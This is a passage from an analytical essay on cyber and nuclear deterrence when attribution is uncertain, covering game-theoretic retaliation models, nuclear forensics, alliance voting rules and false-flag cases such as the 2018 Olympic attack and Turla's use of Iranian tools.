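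Finding the snippet more often would increase attacks at first and then end them. The same equations put North Korea's attack rate at almost 37.5% if analysts can find the snippet in just under a third of attacks. If they can find it in more than a third, the snippet alone is enough to make North Korea lose on average by attacking, so it stops.

### Can a defender have too much certainty?

Baliga and colleagues draw the general lesson that a defender may not benefit from refining evidence that already leads it to retaliate. Suppose a defender always retaliates when it is certain of a suspect's guilt, 90% of the time when it is 80% sure, and half the time when it is 60% sure. A new test splits the 80% cases equally into certain ones and 60% ones. A guilty suspect in these cases used to face a 90% risk of retaliation but now faces 81%, because its risk rises by 10 points if the test proves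 its guilt and falls by 40 if it doesn't.

They conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake, which seems a little too strong. If the remaining doubt is about whether a rival did it, nothing offsets the fall from 90% to 81%, because a suspect can't avoid blame for a rival's attack by holding back. But if the doubt is about whether there was an attack at all, the test also cuts an innocent suspect's risk from 90% to 50%. That makes holding back more attractive, so the test could strengthen or weaken deterrence overall. Proof that turns up often enough can also deter by itself, as in the North Korean example.

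The harm from the snippet also depends on North Korea knowing that American analysts can find it. If the discovery stayed secret, North Korea would keep attacking a quarter of the time, and the United States could punish some of those attacks, certain of who was responsible. But North Korea might eventually notice that the risk of retaliation for an attack had fallen from 50% to 25%, because the United States would no longer retaliate on server evidence alone. A public accusation that cited the snippet would reveal the discovery immediately.

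The harm also depends on the United States deciding case by case. Suppose it could commit to retaliating after server evidence just often enough to make attacks unprofitable. Without the snippet, it would need to retaliate two-thirds of the time it saw such evidence, but with the snippet, one-third of the time would be enough. North Korea would have no reason to attack in either case, but the snippet would cut mistaken retaliation from 17% of rounds to 8%. Evidence that is better in Blackwell's sense can't hurt a defender that can commit, because the defender could always commit to acting as if it had only the old evidence.

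### Telling the attacker more

Deterrence also depends on what attackers know about the defender. A government can't easily demonstrate a cyber weapon, because the other side could then fix the flaw it exploits. In *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), the working paper behind their 2022 article, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt model a defender that is either strong or weak and one potential attacker that doesn't know which. The defender can communicate its strength only through claims that use no resources and can't be proved.

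The defender can't be completely honest in equilibrium, because if the attacker believed every claim, either a strong defender or a weak one would gain by lying. But claims can still be partly informative if a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does. In one numerical example, such claims lower the probability of an attack from 77% to 72%. In another, they raise it from 26% to 73%, yet the defender does slightly better, with an average payoff of −0.249 instead of −0.260, where each attack lowers its payoff by 1. It does better because it makes fewer mistakes when attacks are common, and because the extra attacks come mostly when it is strong and gains the most from retaliating.

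This is a tiny gain for almost three times as many attacks. It depends on the generous assumptions that correct retaliation makes up for 70% to 90% of the damage from an attack and that false evidence appears half the time when there is no attack. A defender that claims to be strong in this equilibrium also retaliates whatever the evidence, so the attacker suffers whether or not it attacks. By the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks 96% of the time after hearing such a claim. Welburn and colleagues kept the result in the 2022 version, but a government that mainly wants to prevent attacks should not try to apply it. There is also always an equilibrium in which the attacker ignores the claims, so making them may not help.

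A well-informed adviser can also leave a defender worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a competent AI adviser whose only goal is the defender's benefit. In one of the paper's games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. If the attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong or weak, its best choice is a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2.

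Adding an adviser that can publicly prove which type the defender is lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. If the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But, as with the snippet, the attacker then treats the absence of proof as evidence of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10.

Private advice can also backfire. In another game, a defender loses 10 if it wrongly guesses which of two situations it is in. Without advice, it declines to guess, and the attacker's best response leaves it with a payoff of 3. If an adviser privately tells it the truth, it can guess correctly. But the attacker expects this and switches to an option that is worse for the defender, whose payoff falls to 2. In both games, the defender would do better if the adviser could commit to saying nothing. The proofs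 show only that such games exist, not how common the problem is. Neither game involves doubt about who attacked.

### Can nuclear forensics deter suppliers?

Nuclear terrorism is a practical test of deterrence through better evidence. Because terrorist groups are hard to retaliate against, the United States also threatens any state that might give them a bomb. According to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, the United States stated in a 2018 strategy that deterring such support requires quick and accurate attribution. A nuclear explosion in a city would be obvious, so the main danger is blaming the wrong supplier.

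Nuclear forensics means analysing nuclear material, or the signals and debris from an explosion, to work out where the material came from and how someone made the device. The proportions of plutonium isotopes show whether the material is weapons-grade or reactor-grade and how much neutron exposure it had in a reactor, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Physics* (2013). The debris also gives clues about the energies of the neutrons in the explosion, from which scientists can infer the bomb's design. The Arms Control Association's *Who Did It?* estimates that these findings would emerge over hours to weeks, which may be too slow for some decisions.

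None of this directly identifies a culprit. *Post detonation nuclear forensics*, a short monograph, describes tracing the debris to a particular actor as extremely difficult. In the United States, a separate Attribution Assessment Group combines the laboratory results with intelligence and law enforcement information. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) acknowledges that those other sources may matter at least as much as forensics.

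The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, think that investigators could probably identify the supplier without much help from a laboratory. They found that investigators had identified the group responsible for 97% of past attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, compared with 73% of high-casualty attacks worldwide. Their policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (International Security), attributes these identifications to phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies.

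Lieber and Press argue that it should also be easy to trace the group to its sponsor. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the sponsors, only Pakistan had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. A government would want to give a bomb only to a group it knew and trusted, and investigators would already know about that relationship. Lieber and Press conclude that handing over a bomb would be as suicidal as launching a nuclear strike directly.

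The 97% figure is weaker support than it looks, because it measures how often investigators identified terrorist groups, not the states behind them. It also comes entirely from conventional attacks. Leah's mostly favorable *Article Review 25* (2013) reports that researchers could identify the attacker in only 40% to 45% of all attacks in the terrorism database. But the rate rises with the number of deaths, so we can reasonably expect a nuclear attack to prompt an enormous and unusually successful investigation.

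The conclusion seems right for deliberate supply by a government, even if the true rate is much lower. By the basic condition for deterrence, if the harm from punishment would be 100 times what a state could gain, raising its risk of punishment by more than one percentage point is enough to deter it. A regime that expects an invasion or a nuclear strike if it is identified would need to be extremely confident of staying hidden.

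The short list of suspects creates another problem, because if Pakistan is the obvious culprit, a less obvious supplier might expect Pakistan to take the blame. Forensics could help most here, since debris that didn't match Pakistani material would remove that cover. The National Academies also point out that forensics might prevent a war against the wrong party.

Leaks that no government intended are much harder to deter. Leah objects that the material might come from an individual, such as the renegade nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks, that might be sources for a terrorist group. Isotopes can help show where material was made, but they can't show whether a government gave it away, an insider sold it or a thief took it. The United States could threaten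 to punish states for thefts as well. This would give them a reason to guard their stocks, but only if better security clearly lowered their risk of punishment.

Nobody has measured how much nuclear forensics deters. The National Academies say it is impossible to know which attacks it has prevented, but believe that a visibly capable program helps deter them. They also reported publicly that two US agencies had cut forensics funding in 2017 and 2018, and warned that American capabilities would decay without steadier support. Lieber and Press had already objected to public complaints of this kind, arguing that such complaints encourage enemies to overestimate their chances of staying anonymous.

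Officials could offer more reassurance, but claims that take no effort to make may not persuade anyone. An exercise is at least harder to fake. Grey Dynamics' *Nuclear Forensics* describes Prominent Hunt 2025, an American exercise that included collecting samples after a simulated nuclear attack. The exercise's stated aims included showing potential suppliers that the United States could trace their material.

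## Fixed retaliation rules or case-by-case judgment

In most of the examples so far, the defender looks at the evidence after a possible attack and then decides what to do. Baliga and colleagues also study a defender that chooses its retaliation rule in advance and has to follow it. They prove that no suspect attacks more often under the best such rule than when the defender decides case by case.

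### What a case-by-case defender ignores

A defender deciding after an attack whether to retaliate can no longer prevent that attack. As before, it retaliates against suspect *i* when its benefit from doing so, yᵢ, exceeds 1 − βᵢ(s), the probability that the suspect is innocent. This comparison leaves out the value of deterring attacks that a suspect would give up if it expected a tougher response.

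A defender that sets its rule beforehand can count those attacks. Its cutoff falls to

1 − βᵢ(s) − γ fᵢ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] lᵢ / D(s),

where D(s) is the bottom of the fraction in the suspicion formula. The extra term is large when many of the suspect's possible gains lie close to the point where it is undecided about attacking (fᵢ), when an attack makes this evidence much more likely (πᵢ − π₀), and when an attack by this suspect is very costly to the defender (lᵢ). That cost includes the damage and any mistaken retaliation, minus the benefit of correct retaliation. Dividing by D(s) makes the term smaller for evidence that often appears for other reasons.

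Suppose suspicion is 70% and the extra term is 0.15. A case-by-case defender retaliates only if its benefit is above 0.30, while the threshold for a committed defender is 0.15. The case-by-case defender is willing to punish a known culprit, unlike Schelling's defender, but is too cautious about the risk of hitting the innocent.

### A tougher rule that is milder after weak evidence

The best retaliation rule isn't tougher in every case. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, a single suspect gets an opportunity to attack half the time. Its gain from attacking is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, and retaliation would inflict a loss of 1. Weak evidence appears a third of the time whether or not the suspect attacks. Strong evidence appears after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time when there is no attack. An attack does damage of 1 to the defender, whose benefit from correct retaliation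 is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6.

A case-by-case defender retaliates after either kind of evidence when its benefit is 0.6, and never when it is 0.2. An attack then raises the suspect's risk of retaliation by only (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2, or 17 percentage points, so the suspect attacks at every opportunity. The best rule is to retaliate 75% of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. This raises the extra risk to 25 points, enough to deter the attacks worth 0.25.

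| | Case by case | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate when the suspect has an opportunity | 100% | 50% |
| Retaliation after weak evidence | 50% | 0% |
| Retaliation after strong evidence | 50% | 75% |
| Rounds with mistaken retaliation | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Share of all retaliation that is mistaken | 37.5% | 50% |

Retaliating on weak evidence doesn't deter attacks here, because attacking doesn't make such evidence any more likely. Under the fixed rule, attacks are half as common, so the chance that the suspect is guilty after weak evidence drops from 50% to 25%.

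The defender's average loss per round falls from about 0.43 to 0.26, and it makes fewer mistakes in total. But half of its retaliations now hit a suspect that did nothing, because the rule has prevented many of the real attacks. A government following such a rule could do better overall yet look more reckless each time it retaliated.

Baliga and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if commitment makes the defender tougher after weaker evidence, it also makes it tougher after stronger evidence of the same kind. The same reasoning explains why. If attack rates stayed the same, the extra term could only make the defender more willing to retaliate. Suspects respond by attacking less, and when one suspect attacks less, suspicion falls more heavily on the others. The rule can become milder only where the drop in attacks has made a false alarm much more likely.

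Commitment also weakens the tendency of one suspect's aggression to encourage another's. If A becomes more aggressive, the defender is more likely to blame A for B's attacks. B's attacks then do the defender more harm, because they may lead it to retaliate against A by mistake. This gives a committed defender an added reason to deter B, which can offset the cover that A provides.

Drawing on these results, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky argue in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* that the United States should commit, through declarations, treaties and standing military orders, to retaliating more than it otherwise would after clearly attributable attacks and less after ambiguous ones. This advice goes a little further than the proofs, which show that leniency after ambiguous evidence can be best but not that it always is.

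They use the same argument against a 2010 proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence of who launched an attack, so the rule would often punish governments for other people's attacks. Such a rule makes more sense when a government can control the attackers. In 2008, Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas accountable for rockets fired by Islamic Jihad. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually restrained Islamic Jihad.

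### Aim at the suspects who will respond

The extra term depends on how a suspect would respond to a slightly greater threat, which may have little to do with how often it attacks. Suppose the defender can raise the extra risk of retaliation from 50% to 60% for one of two suspects, A or B. Out of every 100 opportunities to attack, A would gain more than 0.6 from 90 and between 0.5 and 0.6 from two. B would gain more than 0.6 from 30 and between 0.5 and 0.6 from 20. Raising the risk for A would therefore prevent two attacks, while raising it for B would prevent 20, although A attacks nearly twice as often.

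Baliga and colleagues call suspects like B more deterrable. Such a suspect's attacks may be easy to trace, perhaps because its technology is limited or nobody else imitates it. It may also be unusually sensitive to retaliation because of its vulnerable networks or domestic politics. Deterring B also helps against A, which can no longer hide its own attacks among B's.

This gives them a second objection to the Pentagon's 2018 focus on China and Russia. The objection is right if that focus rests on how aggressive the two countries are. But the Pentagon's cyber strategy describes China and Russia as states that can pose strategic threats, which concerns how much damage they could do. In the model, every attack does the same damage. If a Russian attack on the power grid would do 50 times as much harm as a typical North Korean theft, preventing one such attack could be worth more than preventing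 20 thefts. The model supports focusing on Russia in that case, provided that a stronger threat would change what Russia does.

### Adding weapons to the menu

A defender can usually respond in several ways, from sanctions to missiles. In an extension of the model, each response has three properties: the damage it does to the target, its benefit to the defender if the target is guilty, and its harm to the defender if the target is innocent. The defender picks the response with the largest benefit after subtracting the harm from a mistake multiplied by the chance of making one.

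Adding a weapon more destructive than all the existing ones never increases attacks in this model. The defender either responds as it did before or switches to a response that hurts the attacker more. The threat can therefore only grow, and since every suspect attacks less, none can hide behind an increase in attacks by the others.

Adding a milder weapon can backfire, because the defender may use it instead of a harsher one. Suppose two suspects are equally aggressive, there are no false alarms, and the evidence points to the right one 70% of the time. The existing weapon hurts the target by 1, benefits the defender by 0.4 if the target is guilty, and does harm of 1 if used by mistake. The new weapon hurts the target by only 0.2, benefits the defender by 0.3 if the target is guilty, and does harm of 0.5 if used by mistake.

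At a suspicion of 70%, the old weapon is worth 0.4 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.10 to the defender, and the new, milder one is worth 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The defender therefore switches to the new weapon, and the expected penalty for an attack falls from 0.70 to 0.14. Any attack worth more than 0.14 to the attacker is now worthwhile. This defender would do better to commit never to use the milder weapon.

A milder weapon can also help by letting the defender respond when it would otherwise do nothing. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea. According to Edwards and colleagues, it publicly blamed the North Korean government and imposed largely symbolic sanctions. If the realistic alternative was to do nothing, having sanctions available didn't weaken the threat. Governments rarely answer minor intrusions with force, so a milder option seems most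 dangerous after severe attacks, when it could replace a response that attackers fear.

In 2011 the Obama administration reserved the right to answer cyberattacks with "all necessary means", and the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for nuclear retaliation against devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. Baliga and colleagues say their result gives some support to the spirit of the 2018 policy. They also warn that their model can't capture some objections, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

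The model also leaves out counter-retaliation, since suspects can attack but never respond to being hit. This omission matters more as weapons become more destructive. The defender could subtract the expected harm of a counterstrike from its own benefit from retaliating, but that would treat that harm as fixed, when the target chooses how hard to hit back. The result on harsher weapons is therefore a poor reason to threaten nuclear war over a cyberattack.

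### When silence is the better choice

No retaliation rule will work if the available responses can't hurt the attacker. Edwards and colleagues study this problem in a "blame game" between one attacker and one defender. The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame and its consequences would hurt it, or invulnerable. It could be invulnerable because the defender has no suitable way to respond or doesn't want to legitimize a kind of attack by copying it. The defender may or may not know which type of attacker it faces.

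Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the defender a gain *g*. Blaming an invulnerable one costs it *C*, because it looks powerless or provokes another attack. Saying nothing costs it *n*, for example through public anger at its inaction. If the defender thinks the attacker is vulnerable with probability *v*, blaming is worth *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* and silence is worth −*n*. The defender should therefore blame the attacker when

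*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

If *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold drops to 20%, although the defender has learned nothing new about the attacker.

A defender that knows the attacker is invulnerable should still accuse it if staying silent would be worse than making a futile accusation. Otherwise it should tolerate the attack, which is the model's explanation for the silence of Syria and Japan in the cases described earlier. By contrast, after the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails, public pressure led the United States to blame Russia and promise a strong response, although President Obama openly doubted that public shaming would work on Moscow.

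Edwards and colleagues conclude that a defender rarely gains from improving its own attribution. This follows if the attacker is invulnerable, because identifying an attacker doesn't help when nothing can hurt it. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic for a vulnerable attacker. Under their own conditions, an attacker that would gain 2 from an attack and lose 8 if blamed should hold back once it thinks the defender is more than 25% likely to know the truth. Better attribution could raise the attacker's estimate above 25%.

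The blame game has only one possible attacker, so it has no blame dilution. It also combines two kinds of ignorance, because the defender may not know who attacked or whether blame would hurt. But it includes a risk that the 2020 model assumes away. A promise to retaliate can deter a vulnerable attacker, but if the attacker is invulnerable, the promise only commits the defender to embarrassing itself.

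### How should an alliance vote?

Allies often have to agree on a response, and a strict voting rule may prevent retaliation even when most of them are sure who is guilty. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) treats the vote like a medical test. Failing to retaliate against an attacker is a false negative, and retaliating against an adversary that didn't attack is a false positive. A stricter voting rule makes false positives less likely but false negatives more likely.

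The model gives each member a probability of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a lower probability of doing so by mistake. One of Aambø's cases has four members, with probabilities of 75% and 10%. The results below assume that the members vote independently.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Mistaken retaliation when the adversary did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.6% | 34.4% |
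| 2 of 4 | 94.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% |

NATO decides by consensus, so every member has a veto like the one in the bottom row. Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 sets of probabilities. Equal votes with a threshold of two out of four did best overall, and letting one member decide alone did worst. Excluding one set in which members were almost guessing, the two-out-of-four rule led to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and mistaken retaliation 12% of the time.

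Aambø scores each rule by subtracting the second percentage from the first, the same gap that determines the effective threat in the basic condition for deterrence. But maximizing the gap isn't always sensible, because a threat only has to be large enough to deter. In Aambø's model, an adversary that would gain as much from an unpunished attack as lose from retaliation won't attack if retaliation is at least 50% likely. Requiring three votes in the table would deter it just as well as requiring two, with about one-fourteenth as many mistakes. For an alliance with nuclear weapons, a 12% chance of mistaken retaliation would be intolerable.

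The assumption of independent votes is also very optimistic. Allies share intelligence, and one faulty report could mislead all of them. If all four always voted the same way, every threshold would give 75% correct retaliation and 10% mistaken retaliation. A veto for every member would then protect far less against error than the table suggests. Aambø acknowledges that independence is unrealistic and presents the results as illustrations.

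### What governments announce

Real doctrines rarely commit a state to retaliate. The American statements of 2011 and 2018 kept options open without specifying which attacks would trigger which response. A group of US senators complained in 2018 that the lack of clearly stated consequences had encouraged foreign attacks. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, also called for clearer signalling and described cyber deterrence as depending mainly on political resolve.

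Vagueness has some advantages. If a government promises to retaliate only when damage exceeds $100 million, attackers learn that they can cause $90 million in damage without retaliation. A government can also commit to a rule without making its response to each case predictable. The best rule in the earlier example calls for retaliation in 75% of cases with strong evidence, and the suspect doesn't need to know which cases those are, but it does need to believe the 75% figure. If a doctrine merely reserves the right to respond, the government can still back down every time, which is the problem commitment is supposed to solve.

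Letting military commanders decide whether to retaliate could make a threat more credible. Baliga and colleagues note that a military can penalize commanders who depart from its doctrine, and that in 2018 the United States let the head of its Cyber Command make many retaliation decisions with little consultation. Delegation works as a commitment only if the commander must retaliate or is more willing than the politicians to do so, because a commander who is merely allowed to retaliate still decides case by case.

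American policy in 2026 combines tough language with more delegation. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House released in March, promised to "raise the costs" of aggression. Politico's report, *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026), found little detail on how the government would deter Russia or China.

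In August, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) set up a program under which vetted private companies can hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

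The memorandum contains one fixed rule about attribution. Officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A gang that takes only some of its orders from a government therefore still counts as criminal. This prevents a state from protecting hackers just by keeping its relationship with them unclear. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, points out that the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw in Russia. American companies could attack a group that Moscow regards as its own.

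The public text sets no standard of proof for deciding that a group is guilty, and the procedures for choosing targets must follow a classified annex. Criminals therefore can't tell how much evidence would put them at risk. The program may still disrupt them, but that is a different aim from deterrence. The political scientist Jack Snyder (2026) argues in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* that strategies of disruption may harm adversaries but are unlikely to bring lasting stability. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, objects to the role of companies and considers it unacceptable to let private actors hack back.

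### The case for discretion

In the model, the ability to commit never hurts a defender, because it could always commit to what it would have done anyway. This assumes that the defender knows how reliable its evidence is. Suppose the defender in the earlier example believes that strong evidence appears a sixth of the time when there is no attack, but the true figure is a third and the suspect knows it. Under the defender's 75% rule, attacking then raises the suspect's risk of retaliation by only 12.5 percentage points, so the suspect attacks at every opportunity. The defender still retaliates by mistake in 12.5% of rounds. A defender free to use its judgment could change course as soon as it noticed the problem.

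Investigations also take time, and early conclusions can be wrong. In the Solar Sunrise case, a rule that required retaliation once investigators named a culprit could have led the United States to strike Iraq for something teenagers did. A better rule would require waiting for stronger evidence, but no government can list in advance every kind of evidence it might find.

The promise is also hard to keep, because the 75% rule sometimes requires retaliation when the suspect is only 50% likely to be guilty and the defender would normally want to be 80% sure. Suspects know that few leaders would order a strike on those odds to protect a doctrine's credibility.

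These objections are weakest when mistakes do little harm. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, suggests that governments authorize companies in advance to take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as cutting off access or isolating a machine. Companies would still need government approval to enter someone else's network. This division seems sensible because a company can quickly restore access it cut off by mistake, while an innocent foreign government may not forgive an intrusion.

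The case for a fixed rule of retaliation against states is strongest when an attack is severe and the evidence is clear, since a defender who decides case by case might still hesitate too much. Even then, publishing the exact evidence that would trigger a response is risky, because an impostor would then know what to fake.

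## False flags and hiding behind the usual suspect

An attacker can sometimes avoid blame without faking anything when a rival already has a bad enough reputation. It can also plant evidence against the rival, which makes the attack a false flag, an operation designed to look like someone else's work. Some attackers do this only to escape punishment, while others want the defender and the rival to fight.

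An attacker who hides behind a rival's reputation relies on blame dilution. This works if the rival attacks often and the evidence is weak enough that the rival remains a plausible culprit. Investigators have no forgery to expose, but the attacker can't control where the evidence points.

Planting evidence gives the attacker some control over whom investigators suspect. For this to work, investigators have to find the false evidence and take it seriously, but they don't have to conclude that the rival is guilty. If the defender retaliates only when it is 80% sure who attacked, the attacker can avoid retaliation by making two suspects seem equally likely.

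An attacker that wants to provoke a conflict has to create more than doubt. The defender must become confident enough in the wrong culprit to strike it before anyone exposes the deception.

### Whom to imitate

Baliga and colleagues extend their model by letting one suspect, the mimic, imitate the others. An imitation may succeed or fail, and a failed one produces evidence against a random suspect other than the one imitated, possibly the mimic itself. The mimic cares only about its own risk of retaliation and gains nothing if the defender punishes the suspect it imitated.

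They prove that, other things equal, the mimic imitates a suspect more often if that suspect is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy. For example, a suspect with simple cyber weapons may be easy to copy, so fewer imitations of it fail.

Being easy to identify makes a suspect more attractive to imitate, even though it might seem safer to pose as someone whose attacks always leave investigators guessing. A forgery is safest when there is a lot of genuine evidence of the same kind, and a suspect produces a lot of it only if the defender usually recognizes its attacks.

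Suppose a mimic, M, can imitate X, Y or Z. All four get the same number of opportunities to attack, and the defender notices every attack. M takes 20% of its opportunities, and half of its imitations succeed. Attacks that the defender can't identify, including M's failed imitations, leave no useful evidence. So for every 100 opportunities each actor gets, M produces 10 pieces of false evidence.

If M always posed as Z, which produces only eight pieces of genuine evidence, M would be behind 10 of every 18 attacks that seemed to come from Z, or 56%. If it always posed as X, which produces 48, it would be behind only 17% of the attacks that seemed to come from X. But M can't always pose as X in equilibrium, because the defender would then never suspect it after evidence against Y or Z, and M would do better to pose as one of them instead. M therefore divides its imitations so that the defender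 suspects it equally whether the evidence is against X, Y or Z.

| Suspect | Attack rate | Share of attacks correctly identified | Genuine evidence per 100 opportunities | Share of M's imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 80% | 48 | 67% |
| Y | 20% | 80% | 16 | 22% |
| Z | 20% | 40% | 8 | 11% |

Y and Z attack equally often, but M imitates Y twice as much because the defender recognizes Y's attacks twice as often. Suspicion of M is 12% in all three cases. Detection matters for the same reason, since M cannot hide a forgery among attacks that nobody notices.

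If a defender learned to identify 80% of Z's attacks, suspicion of M would therefore fall to 11%, making M slightly safer. This effect could reverse if the new way of identifying Z relied on evidence that M couldn't fake.

### When everyone can imitate everyone

Baliga and colleagues let only one attacker pose as X because the model could otherwise have several equilibria. If others already pose as X, evidence against X implicates each of them less, which gives another attacker a reason to do the same.

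Suppose A, B and C attack equally often, and each can produce evidence against any of the three equally well. If all three try to make their attacks look like A's, evidence against A leaves each with a suspicion of one third. Sometimes an attempt fails and the evidence points to B or C, but such failures are equally likely to come from any of the three, so the suspicion is the same. No attacker gains by changing whom it tries to implicate. This would also be true if all three tried to implicate B, and the model provides no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

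This is also the worst case for the defender, because it never retaliates if it needs to be more than one-third sure who attacked. Real attackers differ in skill and have some habits that others can't copy, so evidence is rarely this useless.

### The 2018 Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Wi-Fi failed, the website went down and visitors couldn't print their tickets. Within days, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea.

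Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that someone had forged a technical fingerprint in a piece of malware, making it look like the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The evidence at first looked conclusive because the fingerprint exactly matched earlier Lazarus files and nothing else the company had on record. But the apparent motive and some of the methods didn't fit Lazarus, and the researchers discovered the forgery when they compared the fingerprint with the rest of the software.

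The company published this finding a month after the attack. Its press release says the match led researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. Its research blog, Securelist, says they noticed the match on February 13 and thought it "too good to be true" from the beginning.

The software also contained clues pointing elsewhere. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found similarities to software used by North Korean and Chinese groups and to NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that Britain and the United States attribute to Russia. Talos concluded that the attacker couldn't be identified from the software alone.

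South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reported before the closing ceremony that unnamed American intelligence officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They said it had used North Korean internet addresses as part of its disguise. An intelligence report had also found that the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers in early February, which suggests the officials weren't relying only on the software.

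Formal accusations came 32 months later, in October 2020. The UK Government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) stated with at least 95% confidence that a GRU unit was responsible and had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment the same day.

Under the model, a mimic should prefer a suspect like North Korea, which had a long record of attacks and methods that researchers knew well. The Chinese clues fit the model less well, because they made the North Korean ones less convincing. The GRU may have cared more about confusing investigators than about getting North Korea blamed. Russia also had an obvious motive that forged clues could not hide, because Olympic officials had banned its athletes from competing under the Russian flag.

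### Borrowed tools and servers

Russian use of Iranian hacking tools took longer to expose. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published warnings about two tools used by Turla, a group that American officials link to Russia's FSB security service. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) concluded that both tools were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' systems and obtained their tools and lists of victims, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge.

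In some networks, the Iranians seemed to have installed a tool first, and Turla used it later. Someone who had read the first warnings and took these tools as a sign of Russian hacking could therefore have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

The investigation began in 2017 with an attack on a British academic institution, according to Silicon UK's *Russian Cyber-Spies ‘Hijacked Iranian Attack Infrastructure’*, so the public explanation came about two years later. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told reporters that Turla was being opportunistic and wasn't trying to frame Iran. But in Radio Farda's *Hacking The Hackers*, a Reuters report, he describes Turla as posing as an adversary its victims would expect.

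Both descriptions could be right, with access as the main aim and the disguise as a bonus. The case therefore supports the mimicry result less strongly than Baliga and colleagues suggest. An aggressive group has broken into more networks, so a spy that wanted only access would also choose to steal from it.

Turla kept using this approach. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that the group, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. From November 2022, it took over servers belonging to a Pakistan-based spy group and used them to get into Afghan government networks. In India, it mostly limited itself to servers that held files the Pakistani group had already stolen.

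Microsoft points out that this saves effort but has drawbacks. The other group may have chosen targets that don't interest Turla, and if that group is careless, defenders who discover it may also discover Turla. Similar file names suggest that Turla may also have tried to pass as the Pakistani group, but Microsoft isn't sure.

Some groups share access willingly. In 2025, the Slovak security company ESET found four Ukrainian machines that both Turla and Gamaredon, another FSB-linked group, had compromised, according to The Record's *Russian spy groups Turla, Gamaredon join forces to hack Ukraine, researchers say*. Cyber Magazine's *Russian FSB-linked Gamaredon and Turla team up to target high-profile Ukrainian entities* reports that Gamaredon's tools had restarted or installed Turla's software. This sharing hardly matters if Ukraine only wants to know which state to blame, since both groups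 work for the same one.

The Pakistani case is harder for a defender, who may be able to tell who built a tool or server but not who is using it now. Two states may also be spying through the same intrusion. If India finds the Pakistani group's software and stops investigating there, it will correctly identify Pakistan's involvement but miss Russia's.

### When a guilty suspect claims it was framed

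False flags also help the suspects that attackers like to imitate, by making it harder to blame those suspects for their own attacks. In 2009, researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation run from China against government and commercial networks around the world. They said the culprit could be the Chinese state, or another state operating inside China to mislead investigators. Baliga and colleagues think such doubts are a key reason the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China. The United States may also have held back because it spies on other countries.

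Suppose 90% of the evidence against a usual suspect is genuine, and the defender retaliates when it is at least 80% sure. After several well-publicized forgeries, the defender comes to believe that only 75% is genuine. The defender then stops retaliating, although 90% of the evidence is still genuine.

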